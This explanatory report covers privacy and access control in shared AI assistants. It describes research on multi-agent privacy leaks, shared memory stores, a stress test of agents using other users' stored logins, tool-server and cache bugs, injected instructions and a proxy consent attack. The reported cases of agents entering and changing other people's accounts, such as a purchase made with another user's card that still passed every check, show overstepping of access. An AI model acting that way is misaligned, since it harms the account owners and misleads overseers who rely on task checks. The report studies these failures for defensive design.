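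Every scenario has a policy that determines the right answer, and the agents can always reach that answer without disclosing anything improperly. In one hospital scenario, a patient must stay if the physician reports that she is unstable, and the coordinator needs no other fact. No user is malicious, and the users' aims do not conflict.

Gupta and colleagues compared three arrangements of agents. In the first, a single agent has every user's information in its context. In the centralised arrangement, each user has an agent that starts with only that user's information, and all messages between agents go through a coordinator. In the decentralised arrangement, the agents contact each other directly. The researchers tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, with a strong instruction to protect privacy and no memory store. The table shows percentages averaged over the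 eight models.

| Arrangement | Unsuitable facts passed on | Hidden facts exposed to the wrong person | Needed facts gathered | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 36.8 | 100 (by definition) | 96.0 | 71.9 |
| Centralised | 26.4 | 15.3 | 70.0 | 48.9 |
| Decentralised | 19.0 | 16.3 | 56.9 | 53.4 |

Gupta and colleagues assume the single agent's 100 per cent violation rate rather than measure it. They count every hidden fact as exposed because all users talk to the same agent, whatever it tells them. The other violation rates are also somewhat high, since each scenario ran three times and a fact counts as leaked if it leaked in any run. The last two columns are averages over runs.

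Separating the information reduced both kinds of violation, partly because the agents shared less information of every kind. Claude Fable 5.1 performed best under separation, completing 83.3 per cent of tasks as a single agent and about 71 per cent in either of the other arrangements. GPT-6 Astra's completion rate fell from 76.3 to 33.7 per cent with a coordinator, even though it still gathered 78.4 per cent of the needed facts. In every combination of model and arrangement, at least 79.6 per cent of runs leaked something or missed a needed fact.

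Gupta and colleagues then added memory, using GPT-5.6 Sol. Private memory gives each agent its own store, shared memory gives all agents one store that they can read and write, and hybrid memory gives each agent both. In the decentralised arrangement, hybrid memory increased the share of needed facts that the agents gathered by 14.2 to 24.9 percentage points, depending on how strict the privacy instruction was. Under the strictest instruction, it also reduced unsuitable facts in messages between agents from 9.9 to 6.4 per cent.

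But the share of hidden facts that reached the wrong person's agents rose from 14.9–28.0 per cent without memory to 35.6–50.0 per cent with it. Agents sent fewer messages because they could look things up in the store, so the violations moved from messages to the store. Violations stayed high with the other kinds of memory. These figures count a fact as exposed once the wrong person's agent can read it in a store, even if the agent never mentions it. On the other hand, each memory lasted for only one run, whereas a firm's store would collect facts for months.

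### Why the models' judgement is the bottleneck

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models' judgement limits what any of these arrangements can achieve. The mistakes GPT-5.6 Sol made as a single agent support this. It passed on only 0.2 per cent of personal facts unrelated to the task, so it could withhold information when the case was obvious. But it passed on 35.7 per cent of private details attached to a needed fact, such as the reason for Alice's absence, and 42.9 per cent of facts that looked relevant but had no role in the policy.

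In one family of tasks, assigning software jobs to staff, the researchers marked which facts were sensitive and gave the model a version of each needed fact without the private detail. Violations fell substantially, so the model could apply decisions about what to keep private once somebody else had made them. In ordinary use nobody would prepare the facts this way, and the model would have to make those decisions itself.

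Two filters on the model's output cut the share of unsuitable facts from 24.8 to about 6 per cent, but the share of needed facts also fell, from 97.0 to 74.6 per cent with one filter and 77.9 per cent with the other. A small model trained specifically for contextual integrity did worse than the general models and passed on 76.2 per cent of the unsuitable facts. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* mentions a similar trade-off in HEAMS, another evaluation, where a restrictive recall policy reduced leaks but also held back information that the agent was allowed to share.

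The exact rates are less certain than the overall pattern. Two language models counted the violations, and they agreed with the majority of human raters on 88.7 per cent of decisions. People who reviewed the labels in the three computing-related task families agreed with 86.5 per cent of the labels on suitability and 80.6 per cent of those on who may know a fact. Some of the counted violations might therefore seem acceptable to a reasonable colleague. The disagreement also suggests that people find these judgements hard, and that a better model may not settle every case.

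In the memory test, PiSAs gave every agent full access to the shared store, so only the models' judgement protected what was in it. An access rule in the software could have kept a hidden fact from the wrong agent even after another agent had saved it there. The test therefore does not show that all shared stores leak this much.

### Permissions that change over time

Software can enforce such a rule if it has a record of where each note came from and who may open those sources. In 2025, Rezazadeh and colleagues proposed such a design, called Collaborative Memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* explains that it represents access as a graph linking principals to resources, and that the links can change over time. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) adds that its records carry immutable provenance, a fixed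 account of where each one came from.

Suppose the firm has two resources, a price list and a ledger. Alice and the finance agent may open both. The offer agent, which writes to customers, may open only the price list. Bob can normally open only the price list too, but in July he is covering for Alice and may also open the ledger. That month, the finance agent saves two notes. One gives the list price of a chair and comes from the price list. The other gives the lowest price at which the firm still makes a profit, which the agent worked out from both resources.

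Let $R(m)$ be the set of resources behind a note $m$, and let $P_t(u)$ and $P_t(a)$ be the resources that user $u$ and agent $a$ may open at time $t$. A simple rule is to return the note only if

$$R(m) \subseteq P_t(u) \cap P_t(a),$$

so that the user and the agent serving that user must both have access to everything behind the note.

| Who asks, and through which agent | List price | Lowest profitable price, in July | Lowest profitable price, in August |
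|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, finance agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bob, finance agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bob, offer agent | Yes | No | No |

When Alice returns in August, an administrator removes the link between Bob and the ledger. Nobody has to find or edit the note, because the software compares the note's sources with the current links at every search. The condition on the agent is useful even in July, when Bob is allowed to know the lowest profitable price, because it prevents the offer agent from putting that price into a letter to a customer by mistake.

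Removing the link doesn't take back what Bob has already received. He may remember the price, and if he saved it in his own notes in July, the rule can hide that copy only if the copy also lists the ledger as a source.

Permissions can also go wrong when somebody regains access. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* proposes testing three versions of the same history, in which a collaborator keeps access to a document, loses it, or loses it and later gets it back. When the collaborator has lost access, the assistant may still share the document because of an outdated policy in memory. It may also keep refusing after the collaborator regains access, because it has stored the earlier refusal. Restoring a backup can similarly bring back notes and permissions that an administrator has since removed. The survey requires current deletions and permissions to be applied to whatever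 the backup restores.

The proposal draws partly on *GateMem* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether an assistant that several people share, for example in a hospital or a household, shows each of them only what they are allowed to see.

### Facts that lose their owner

An access rule based on a note's sources works only if the note lists every source. Memory systems seldom keep just what the user typed. They extract facts, merge similar notes and write summaries, and any of these steps can lose the record of who owns the information.

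Suppose the assistant extracts the fact that Keller AG may close from Alice's note and saves it as a separate record without an owner. If the software lets everyone read such records, Bob can now find it. A tester who only tried to open Alice's note as another user would miss the leak. It would be safer to let nobody read these records until an administrator assigns an owner. Users would temporarily lose access to some useful facts, but they would notice that, whereas Alice is unlikely to notice that others can read hers.

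Merging notes from different users makes access control harder. Engram, the memory system in Deng's tests, treats two notes as duplicates when their cosine similarity reaches 0.92. Suppose Alice and Bob have each saved that Keller AG has moved, and Alice's note adds that it moved to a cheaper office because of its debts. If the software keeps Alice's version and lets both of them read it, Bob learns about the debts. If only people with access to both sources may read the merged note, Bob can no longer read a fact he supplied. Keeping both notes avoids these problems and takes only a little more storage.

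A summary needs a longer list of sources, since anything in the model's context may have influenced the text. LinEra, a scheme by Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, records everything the model could see when it wrote a note. Deleting a source then makes every note that depends on it unreadable. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* reports a test of LinEra on ten long conversations, using a small Qwen model. Deleting 1 per cent of the messages erased 73.0 per cent of the derived notes when the model had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8 per cent when it had processed four messages at a time.

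The loss also made the answers worse. After the deletion, a standard score for questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole-session summaries, but only from 31.8 to 30.7 with short ones. LinEra deals with deletion, but under the rule for Bob and the ledger, withdrawing a permission would affect about as much of the memory. If one summary covers Alice's whole day and a single sentence in it comes from the ledger, Bob loses the entire summary in August. A firm that wants to control access closely therefore needs short notes with few sources.

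### A check that one path left out

A correct rule still fails if part of the code doesn't apply it. Margalit and colleagues found an example in MemClaw, a commercial memory service that some of them helped build. MemClaw keeps tenants apart and divides each tenant's agents into groups called fleets. A record may be open to one agent, to one fleet or more widely. An agent can search for records or fetch one directly by its identifier.

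On 30 May 2026, the direct fetch checked the tenant but not the agent. The researchers gave an agent a key that should not have let it read other fleets' records, and the agent still received one of those records. The service had already identified the agent, but the code that fetched the record did not use that information. Margalit and colleagues call this a confused deputy, because the code used its own access to the whole tenant on behalf of an agent with much less access.

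The service fixed the fetch the next day. In a repeat test, it refused all 36 cross-fleet fetches by agents without permission. It allowed all 36 by agents with permission and all 12 fetches within the same fleet.

Until then, an identifier was in effect a password for its record. Long random identifiers are hard to guess, but software tends to copy them. In another of the study's tests, each derived note listed the identifier of the note it came from, which is information an access rule needs. If a shared summary had included such a list, its readers could have used the identifiers to get around the rule and read the private notes behind the summary.

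Search had a different weakness. The researchers ran searches limited to the caller's own fleet, using a tenant-wide key. In 72 of 164 cases, the search returned a record outside the caller's scope, and in 4 of 28 cases it missed one the caller was allowed to see. Only 20 of the 164 cases involved agents from the record's own fleet, so at least 52 of the 72 leaks crossed fleets. Yet in a separate test of the same service, 80 searches by agents from other fleets returned nothing they weren't allowed to see. These results are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear how reliable the filter is. The fix the paper describes covers only the direct fetch.

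Margalit and colleagues tested their own service. An independent test would be stronger evidence, but they had little reason to invent a fault, and they could read the code and see why the fetch failed. They took all their measurements from one tenant, so the results do not show how well MemClaw separates its customers.

*memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, deals with the same risk in an interface where people approve, reject or delete an agent's notes. Each command looks for a note that matches both the identifier and the agent, so someone who has only the identifiers of another agent's notes finds nothing. Every mismatch produces the same error message. MemClaw's corrected fetch answers as if a forbidden record did not exist. Both systems avoid the Multics problem, where an error message revealed which names were registered. But all operators of memorywire's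 interface share one access token, so it does not separate them from one another.

These faults would matter less if the fleets shared less. With a separate database and key for each fleet, the forgotten check would have exposed records only within a fleet. When fleets share a database, programmers have to remember this check each time they add a new way to read it. Requiring all reads to go through a single function would reduce this risk, as the principle of complete mediation recommends.

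### What a common store is good for

If the firm kept all its memory stores separate, it would lose some useful knowledge. Hybrid memory in PiSAs helped agents gather more of the information they needed, but a good part of it reached the wrong agents. Hu and colleagues' ShareMem, which pools only procedures, provides some of the same benefit with less exposure. Its gains were modest and came mainly on unfamiliar websites. A firm with many new employees or frequently changing software would therefore probably gain more than one whose staff have done the same work for years.

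However, procedures are not always safe to share. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that serves a research group. One user runs crystallography experiments, and the agent saves successful methods and settings in a shared playbook. When a colleague later asks what the group is doing, the agent may summarise the playbook and reveal unpublished work. This could happen even if the playbook contained only procedures. In Alice and Bob's firm, a shared procedure for preparing the sale of a subsidiary would reveal that somebody was preparing such a sale.

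A fixed list of private subjects would not solve this, because people disagree about what is private. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) builds this disagreement into its test of shared memory. Each invented user has nine items of personal information that are always private, and one fact for each category in a privacy survey. Real survey answers determine which of those survey-category facts the user considers private, so the same kind of fact may be private for one user and not for another. The researchers leave the facts in ordinary-looking files, such as a half-completed loan application called form.txt. They record separately whether the agent opens the file, whether the fact reaches the program that writes memories, and whether it ends up in the user's own store or somebody else's, so they can see which step needs fixing.

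A common store is also useful only if people can correct it. In all 90 cases where MemClaw accepted two contradictory records, it marked the older one as outdated. But a duplicate filter ran first and rejected 206 of 400 writes. The filter can mistake a correction for a copy, because "the supplier is in Basel" and "the supplier is in Bern" are nearly the same text. Margalit and colleagues note that their test also contained many real duplicates, so the rejection rate is weak evidence about normal use. They recommend checking for contradictions before duplicates.

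The firm could keep notes private by default and check selected ones before copying them into the common store. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes two systems with checks on sharing. MAPLE-Guard checks a private entry when it becomes shared and when other agents later use it. Zep Agent Skills lets the receiving group decide whether to admit a procedure from elsewhere, and withdraws a procedure from search if somebody deletes the record of a run that supported it. The firm's assistant could ask Alice whether it may copy the supplier's new address into the common store. The note about Keller AG's debts would stay in her private store unless she chose to share it.

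## Shared credentials and tool connections

A memory store can also contain passwords, which can let an assistant act on the wrong user's account as well as reveal information. If the assistant finds Alice's login for a hotel website while serving Bob, it can cancel her room. The assistant would then be a confused deputy, like the MemClaw code that used its tenant-wide access to fetch records for an agent with much narrower access. Tool connections add a separate danger, because a server that handles several users at once can send a reply meant for one user to another, even when everyone has logged in correctly.

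### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), calls his account "nearly true", with inessential details changed. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler kept a statistics file in the same directory to record which language features people used, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. It could also write debugging output to whatever file the user named.

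Tymshare also kept its billing records in SYSX. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it. According to Hardy, the fault was that it had no way to specify which authority it was using for a given write. Checking the file name would not have been a good fix, because users could have legitimate reasons to send output to another directory, even to SYSX if they had proper access, and the billing file was not the only sensitive one there. Tymshare instead let programs choose explicitly between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

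Hardy's remedy is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and authorises whoever holds it to use that file. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass the compiler another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler. Hardy had an interest in this remedy because his employer developed an operating system based on capabilities, but his diagnosis of the problem does not depend on it.

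### An agent that holds many people's logins

An agent with a shared store of logins has a separate source of authority for each person whose login it holds. In Hardy's compiler example, the user chose the billing file himself, but an agent can reach the wrong target without anyone naming it. Bob might ask only to change his hotel booking, and a search then brings up Alice's login.

*Whose Credential Is It?* tests how often this does damage, using AppWorld, a simulated environment with apps such as Amazon, Gmail and the payment service Venmo. AppWorld has 99 invented users, and nobody in the test is an attacker. The researchers measured three events separately:

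- Exposure ($E$): another user's login enters the agent's prompt.
- Use ($B$, for behaviour): the agent makes at least one call in that user's account.
- Change ($S$, for state): the other user's account is different afterwards.

They identified use from the session token attached to each call, and change by comparing the account's records before and after the run.

The store contained 763 logins from earlier sessions, and the software fetched the five notes most similar to each of 414 tasks. For 84.7 per cent of the apps that the tasks required, those notes included another user's login. Varying the type of note, query and search, and fetching between three and ten notes, gave rates from 28.9 to 99.6 per cent. Only separating the store by user prevented this exposure, as one would expect when the search compares texts and ignores who owns them.

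But the agents rarely used the other people's logins that the search returned. DeepSeek Flash used one in none of 60 tasks when the notes described earlier sessions, and in three of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 used none in 30 tasks with the second kind of note. Both models also ignored other people's logins in notes written by a language model, but the evidence is weak for the plain version of those notes, because the agent saw a usable password in only seven of 60 tasks.

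Misuse became common when the memory lacked the user's own login and offered a single login that belonged to someone else but was worded as the user's own. The user's login was already often missing from the shared store, where for 79.5 per cent of required apps every login the search returned belonged to someone else. With the fetched notes reworded as the user's own records, DeepSeek used a wrong login in eight of 60 tasks when it received five notes, and in 34 to 36 when it received only the nearest one. Several conflicting logins probably alert the agent that something is wrong, and fetching only one note to save space in the context would remove that warning.

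### The stress test

The researchers deliberately created both conditions by replacing one login in an accurate memory of the user's logins with another user's valid login for the same app. They ran 35 tasks with each of seven models and changed only the wording of the notes. The first column of figures in the table shows how many of the 35 runs used the other person's account, and the second shows how many of those runs also changed that account.

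| Model | User's own record, no owner named | Account changed | Record with owner tag at the end | Tag and a caution | Note about an earlier session, no owner named | Same note, owner named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 31 | 10 | 23 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 15 | 28 | 16 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 13 | 15 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
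| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 14 | 28 | 23 | 18 | 0 |

When the login was worded as the user's own record, every model used it in at least 28 of 35 runs. Without any memory, no model entered another person's account. Adding the user's own login beside the other person's reduced misuse from 31 runs to one with DeepSeek and from 31 to none with Sonnet.

The rates are high partly because the agents were following instructions. The notes appeared under a heading, written as if by the user, that described them as credentials from "my previous sessions" and told the agent it could log in with them directly. *Whose Credential Is It?* concedes that using them was arguably what the instructions asked for. The only warning was that the username did not match the user's name and email address, which were also in the prompt. The test therefore shows what happens when a memory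 system has mislabelled a login, but not how often that occurs.

The agents rarely noticed the mistake afterwards. In an earlier set of tasks, DeepSeek looked at the account's profile in 12 of the 98 runs where it had logged in as someone else, and Sonnet did so in 5 of 116.

### From exposure to a changed account

The chance of damage is the product of three factors:

$$\Pr[S] = \Pr[E] \times \Pr[B \mid E] \times \Pr[S \mid B].$$

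In the stress test, exposure is certain, so $\Pr[E] = 1$. DeepSeek used the foreign login in 31 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 10 of those 31. The result is

$$1 \times \frac{31}{35} \times \frac{10}{31} = \frac{10}{35},$$

or about 29 per cent. A tester who measures only exposure in effect assumes that the other two factors are also 1. Under ordinary retrieval, DeepSeek's worst result was three runs in 60. If about a third of such runs also changed an account, as in the stress test, damage would follow in fewer than 2 per cent of tasks.

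The formula is exact only if the agent needs a login in its prompt to enter another person's account, and if that account can change only through its owner's session. Both conditions hold in AppWorld. The second would fail in Alice and Bob's firm, because Bob can send Alice a message or edit a file they share. The formula would leave out any damage done that way.

The count of changed accounts also omits cases where a model only read the account. When DeepSeek, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 entered the wrong Gmail account, they mostly just read the owner's mail, which doesn't show up in the records the researchers compared. Anyone would consider it harm if a colleague's assistant read their mail. Misuse on Amazon more often changed something, in 9 to 12 of each model's 18 to 21 runs.

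An ordinary test of task completion can pass an agent that used the wrong person's account. One simulated user, Andrew, asked DeepSeek to buy earbuds. DeepSeek logged in as Katie, paid 230 dollars with her saved card and had the earbuds sent to her address. The run passed all nine of AppWorld's checks. In 29 runs, DeepSeek, Sonnet or GPT-5.4 passed the official check while using another person's account. The researchers had full records for 28 of these runs, and in 19 of those 28, the other person's account had changed.

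### Putting the owner's name beside the login

The last two columns of the table compare notes that differ only in whether they name the owner. One reads like "Earlier session: logged into Gmail", followed by the username and password, and the other begins "Earlier session for Norman Smith". Naming the owner reduced misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1, counting an additional set of 30 tasks for DeepSeek and Sonnet.

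Three of the seven models hardly misused the unnamed notes either, so the evidence that names help comes from the other four. The researchers chose this as their main comparison after collecting most of the data, and they describe it as exploratory. Follow-up tests with conditions fixed in advance make the effect much more convincing. In 720 runs where a sentence named the owner of the foreign login, neither DeepSeek nor Sonnet misused it once. The effect persisted when usernames were phone numbers, so the agents were not simply matching the name with an email address. In that test, each model misused 17 of 35 unnamed notes and none of the named ones.

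The agent also has to know which user it is serving. When the researchers removed the line that gave the user's name and contact details, agents misused named notes in 9 of 95 runs, compared with 1 of 390 with the line.

Other ways of marking the owner were less reliable. In one run, a user called Denise asked Sonnet to star emails from her coworkers. The stored Gmail login ended with a tag marking the account as Norman's, but Sonnet logged in anyway and changed the stars on 54 of his email threads. With an owner field at the start of the line, DeepSeek misused logins four times and Sonnet three times, compared with 23 and 28 times with a tag at the end. The two forms also differ in syntax, so position may not fully explain the difference. Adding an instruction to use only the current user's logins cut misuse from 31 runs to 13 with DeepSeek, but only from 31 to 25 with Sonnet.

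When every stored login was correct, DeepSeek, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 completed three to five fewer tasks out of 35 with the named session notes than with no memory. They also looked up the user's password again in 14 to 26 runs, compared with eight or nine for plain records. Lookups were about as frequent when the same notes had no names, so the narrative form seems to cause the extra lookups more than the names do. When a plain record began with the owner field, DeepSeek and Sonnet each looked up the password in only ten runs. A designer could therefore choose that format and accept a little more misuse in return for fewer lookups.

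The login may not have belonged in memory. AppWorld always lets the agent request the current user's password, and none of the ways of writing the stored logins improved task success or lowered the cost. A firm whose assistant can request passwords in the same way would have little reason to let it keep them in notes. Memory might be more useful where the agent would otherwise have to ask a person for the password each time.

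### A second layer behind access control

Labelling a login with the wrong name removes most of the protection. When the researchers put the current user's name on someone else's login, DeepSeek and Sonnet used it in 13 and 19 of 35 runs with session notes. When the name came at the start of a plain record, they used the login in 32 and 30 runs, about as often as when the record had no label. A memory system could easily make this mistake if it guessed that a login belonged to whoever was talking to the assistant when it merged two notes.

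A false claim can also lead the agent to use a named account. In ten tasks, the researchers added a sentence in which the user claimed permission to manage the other person's account. DeepSeek acted in that account in nine runs and Sonnet in eight, while neither did so without the sentence. From the names, the agent could identify which login to use. Somebody with real permission might write the same sentence, and the agent could not tell from the prompt whether it was true.

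*Whose Credential Is It?* treats owner names as a second layer behind access control because a named password is still in the context, and the model still decides what to do with it. In 3 of 105 runs with named session notes, the agent avoided the other person's account but first tried that person's password with the current user's username. The login failed, but the agent had already sent the password to the service. A separate store for each user would have kept the password out of the prompt. The paper recommends separate stores, and also recommends taking the owner's name from an authenticated session when a note is written, so that the name can still help if a login gets past that separation.

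Identifying a note's owner later is much less reliable. A language model given a list of all 99 users could identify the owners of 69 per cent of unnamed notes, but none of the owners whose username was a phone number. A filter that kept only notes attributed to the current user reduced DeepSeek's misuse from 35 of 60 runs to none when a single note was fetched. But it left the memory empty for 44 to 48 of the 60 tasks, because most of the fetched notes belonged to other users.

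### How one client's reply reaches another

A correct login doesn't protect a user's data if the reply goes to somebody else. Server programs often keep a pool of open database connections, assign one to each request and return it to the pool afterwards. This is faster than opening a new connection every time, but it makes each connection a common mechanism, and anything left in it is shared state.

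A shared connection failed in ChatGPT in March 2023, when it was still a chat service and not an agent. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* attributes the failure to a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that connected OpenAI's servers to a store of user information. Each connection had one queue for requests and one for replies, and the library took the next reply in the queue as the answer to the current request.

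Suppose the server cancels Alice's request after sending it but before the reply arrives. The connection returns to the pool with her reply still pending. Bob's request uses that connection next and receives Alice's reply. Usually the reply was the wrong type for the second request, and the user got an error. But if the type matched, the server accepted the reply as the second user's.

At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that caused many more request cancellations. Some users then saw titles from other people's chat histories, and may have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation. The bug may also have exposed payment details, including names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2 per cent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in a nine-hour window. OpenAI believed that very few people's details had reached anyone else, because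 a subscriber had to open a misdirected email or a particular account page to see them.

OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and worked with the library's maintainers to fix the bug. It also added checks that data from the store belongs to the user who requested it. These checks are probably more useful to other designers than the fix, since they can also catch mismatches caused by other bugs.

### A server instance reused for several clients

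Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside services. A client in the agent's software sends requests to a server that offers the tools. In February 2026, GitHub's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026) described two faults in the protocol's official TypeScript kit, which many developers would use to build such a server.

One fault involved the transport, the object that carries messages between server and client. Clients number their requests, and the kit's standard client starts at zero. If Alice's and Bob's clients both send a request numbered zero through the same transport, Bob's request overwrites the record of where to send Alice's answer. When her answer is ready, the server looks up request zero and sends the answer to Bob. The fault could affect any type of request, including ordinary tool calls.

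The other fault arose when a developer gave each client its own transport but connected them all to one server object, which stored only the latest transport. While handling Alice's request, the server could send Bob progress messages or questions meant for Alice. This happened without an error only if the two clients' numbers matched. Messages the server sent outside a request went to whichever client had connected last, whether or not the numbers matched.

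The faults affected versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3, and OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), a public vulnerability database record, lists their severity as 7.1 out of 10. Exposure depended on how the developer had set up the server. Servers with one client were safe, as were those that created a new server object and transport for each session. Servers that kept no sessions and reused both objects could leak every type of request when several clients were active.

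Version 1.26.0 stops with an error when code attempts the unsafe reuse. Developers who could not upgrade immediately could avoid both faults by creating new objects for each request or session. This applies least common mechanism almost exactly as Saltzer and Schroeder meant it, because each client gets its own copy of something that several clients had shared.

### Asana's tool server

The project management company Asana had a similar exposure in a live service. On 1 May 2025, it released an MCP server that let AI tools read and manage customers' projects. On 4 June, Asana found a bug that could have shown one organisation's information to users in another, according to the security company UpGuard (2025), which quotes Asana's notice to customers. The exposure was limited to the kinds of items the person using the server had permission to see, such as projects and tasks.

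TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that the bug affected about 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers. The 1,000 figure comes from Asana's statement to the news site BleepingComputer. UpGuard found no indication that attackers had used the bug or that anyone had viewed another organisation's data.

Asana took the server offline, corrected the code and notified customers on 16 June. The server was working again the next day, according to status messages collected in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025). Customers had to reconnect manually and could ask for logs to check whether their data had reached anyone else.

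Asana's notice attributed the incident to a bug in its code but didn't describe the bug. It may have been a missing permission check, as in MemClaw, or a misdirected reply, as in the TypeScript kit. The incident shows that a tool server can mix up tenants for a month before anybody notices, but it doesn't help much in deciding which defence would have worked.

### One account for everyone, or a credential for each user and task

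The simplest way to connect the firm's assistant to the ledger is a service account, a single login that the assistant uses for all employees. Alternatively, the software could use Alice's access when it serves Alice and Bob's when it serves Bob. It could go further and issue a new credential for each task, valid for perhaps fifteen minutes and only for the files the task needs.

Let $P(u)$ be the files that user $u$ may open, and $N(k)$ the files that task $k$ needs. During that task, the assistant's tools can reach

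$$\bigcup_v P(v), \qquad P(u) \qquad \text{or} \qquad P(u) \cap N(k)$$

under the three arrangements in turn, where the first expression combines the files of all users. Suppose 50 employees each have 40 files that nobody else may open, and Bob's task needs three of his. The service account can reach 2,000 files, Bob's own credential 40, and the task credential three.

| | Service account | Credential for each user | Short-lived credential for each user and task |
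|---|---|---|---|
| Bob asks for Alice's ledger | The ledger opens unless the assistant refuses | The ledger refuses | The ledger refuses |
| A job application that Alice opens contains an injected instruction to fetch the payroll | The payroll opens | The payroll opens, because Alice may read it | The payroll refuses |
| The ledger's log names | The assistant | The user | The user and the task |
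| Someone finds a copy in an old note | It works until an administrator changes it | It works until it expires or someone revokes it | It has probably expired |
| A job runs at night with nobody present | It runs | It needs permission that the user gave earlier | The same, and someone must have defined the task |

With a service account, Alice's and Bob's requests reach the ledger under the same identity, so the assistant itself has to check what each of them is allowed to do. Hardy's compiler had the same problem. The firm can write ordinary software to make that check, but a programmer may forget it for one tool, as happened with MemClaw's direct fetch. If the firm leaves the check to the model, it relies on the kind of judgement that usually failed in the stress test when a note presented a login as the user's own and did not name its owner.

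Giving each user a separate credential moves the permission check to the ledger. This works best if the software attaches the credential to the tool call and never shows it to the model, because a model that has never seen Alice's password can't save it or give it to Bob. In AppWorld, the agents saw passwords as text, so a password could end up in a note.

Even when each user has a separate credential, Alice's covers both payroll and the job applications she opens. A task credential limited to the applications folder keeps them apart. It is also closer to a capability in Hardy's sense than Alice's general access is, because whoever grants it has to choose particular files. An injected instruction could still cause the agent to misuse the files in that folder.

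Model Context Protocol (2026) includes part of this design. A client that requests a token, a string that proves access, must name the server it wants to use, and the server must check that the token is meant for it. A token for the calendar server therefore does not work on the ledger server. Tokens for the current version of Asana's server likewise work only on that server. This limits where a stolen token can be used, but the token can still carry far more authority on its intended server than one task needs.

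Identifying Alice is harder at the next step, when the assistant calls a tool server that must then read the ledger. Her token is valid only at the tool server, and the protocol's security guidance forbids passing it on. *MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025) pointed out that the June 2025 version of the protocol had no standard way for the server to log in to the service behind it. One solution is to exchange Alice's token for a new one that is valid at the ledger and still identifies her. *OAuth in MCP* (tianpan.co, 2026) reported in May 2026 that a request to support such exchanges was still open and that companies were improvising. Both sources are personal blogs, but they describe a real gap for the firm to look for. If the tool server uses one service account for the ledger, it becomes the confused deputy, however carefully the assistant identified Alice.

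A shared identity can also mislead the service that grants access. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack on proxy servers that connect many clients to an outside service under one fixed client name. Suppose Alice approves the proxy once, and the outside service records this in a cookie. An attacker then registers his own client with the proxy and gets Alice to open a link. Because both clients share the proxy's name, the outside service can't distinguish the attacker's client from the one Alice approved. It finds the cookie and skips the approval page, and the attacker's client receives a code that gives it access. The proxy can prevent this by asking Alice to approve each client separately.

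Short-lived credentials also have drawbacks. Somebody has to decide what access each task needs before it starts, and the task stops if they allow too little. If the assistant asks Alice to approve every extension, she may begin to approve them without reading. The service that issues the credentials is itself a common mechanism, and a fault in it could give anyone access to anything. But it is a small program that does only one thing, so the firm can examine it far more thoroughly than it can examine a language model.

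One shared service account is enough for a tool that only looks up public exchange rates, because it gives access only to data Bob could see anyway. A ledger or mailbox justifies the extra work of giving each user a separate credential. The firm would still need separate server objects or a check on each reply, because the TypeScript fault could send Alice's answer to Bob even if her credential was valid.

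## Shared caches and what their timing reveals

A server that sends every reply to the right customer can still reveal information about other customers through how quickly it replies. The usual cause is a prefix cache, which lets the server skip work when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. If several customers share the cache, a fast reply can mean that another customer recently sent that text.

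### How a prefix cache saves work

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can produce the first word of an answer. Each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so later text doesn't affect the keys and values of earlier tokens. Two prompts with the same first 5,000 tokens therefore have the same keys and values for those tokens, whatever follows.

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two users who each address the model as an IT expert, one asking how to install Windows and the other how to install Linux. The server can reuse the keys and values from the first request and process only the word "Linux" for the second, so it sends the first word of the answer sooner. The prompts have to match from the first token, because a different opening word changes the keys and values of every later token.

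To find stored work, the server cuts each prompt into blocks, which are 16 tokens long in the widely used server program vLLM. It gives each block a label, which is a hash $H$ (a short fingerprint) of the block's tokens $b_j$ and the previous label:

$$h_0 = H(b_0), \qquad h_j = H(h_{j-1}, b_j).$$

If two blocks have the same label, their prompts are identical from the beginning of the prompt through the end of that block. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) points out that the labels depend on the text and not on who sent it, so one tenant's prompt can match another's.

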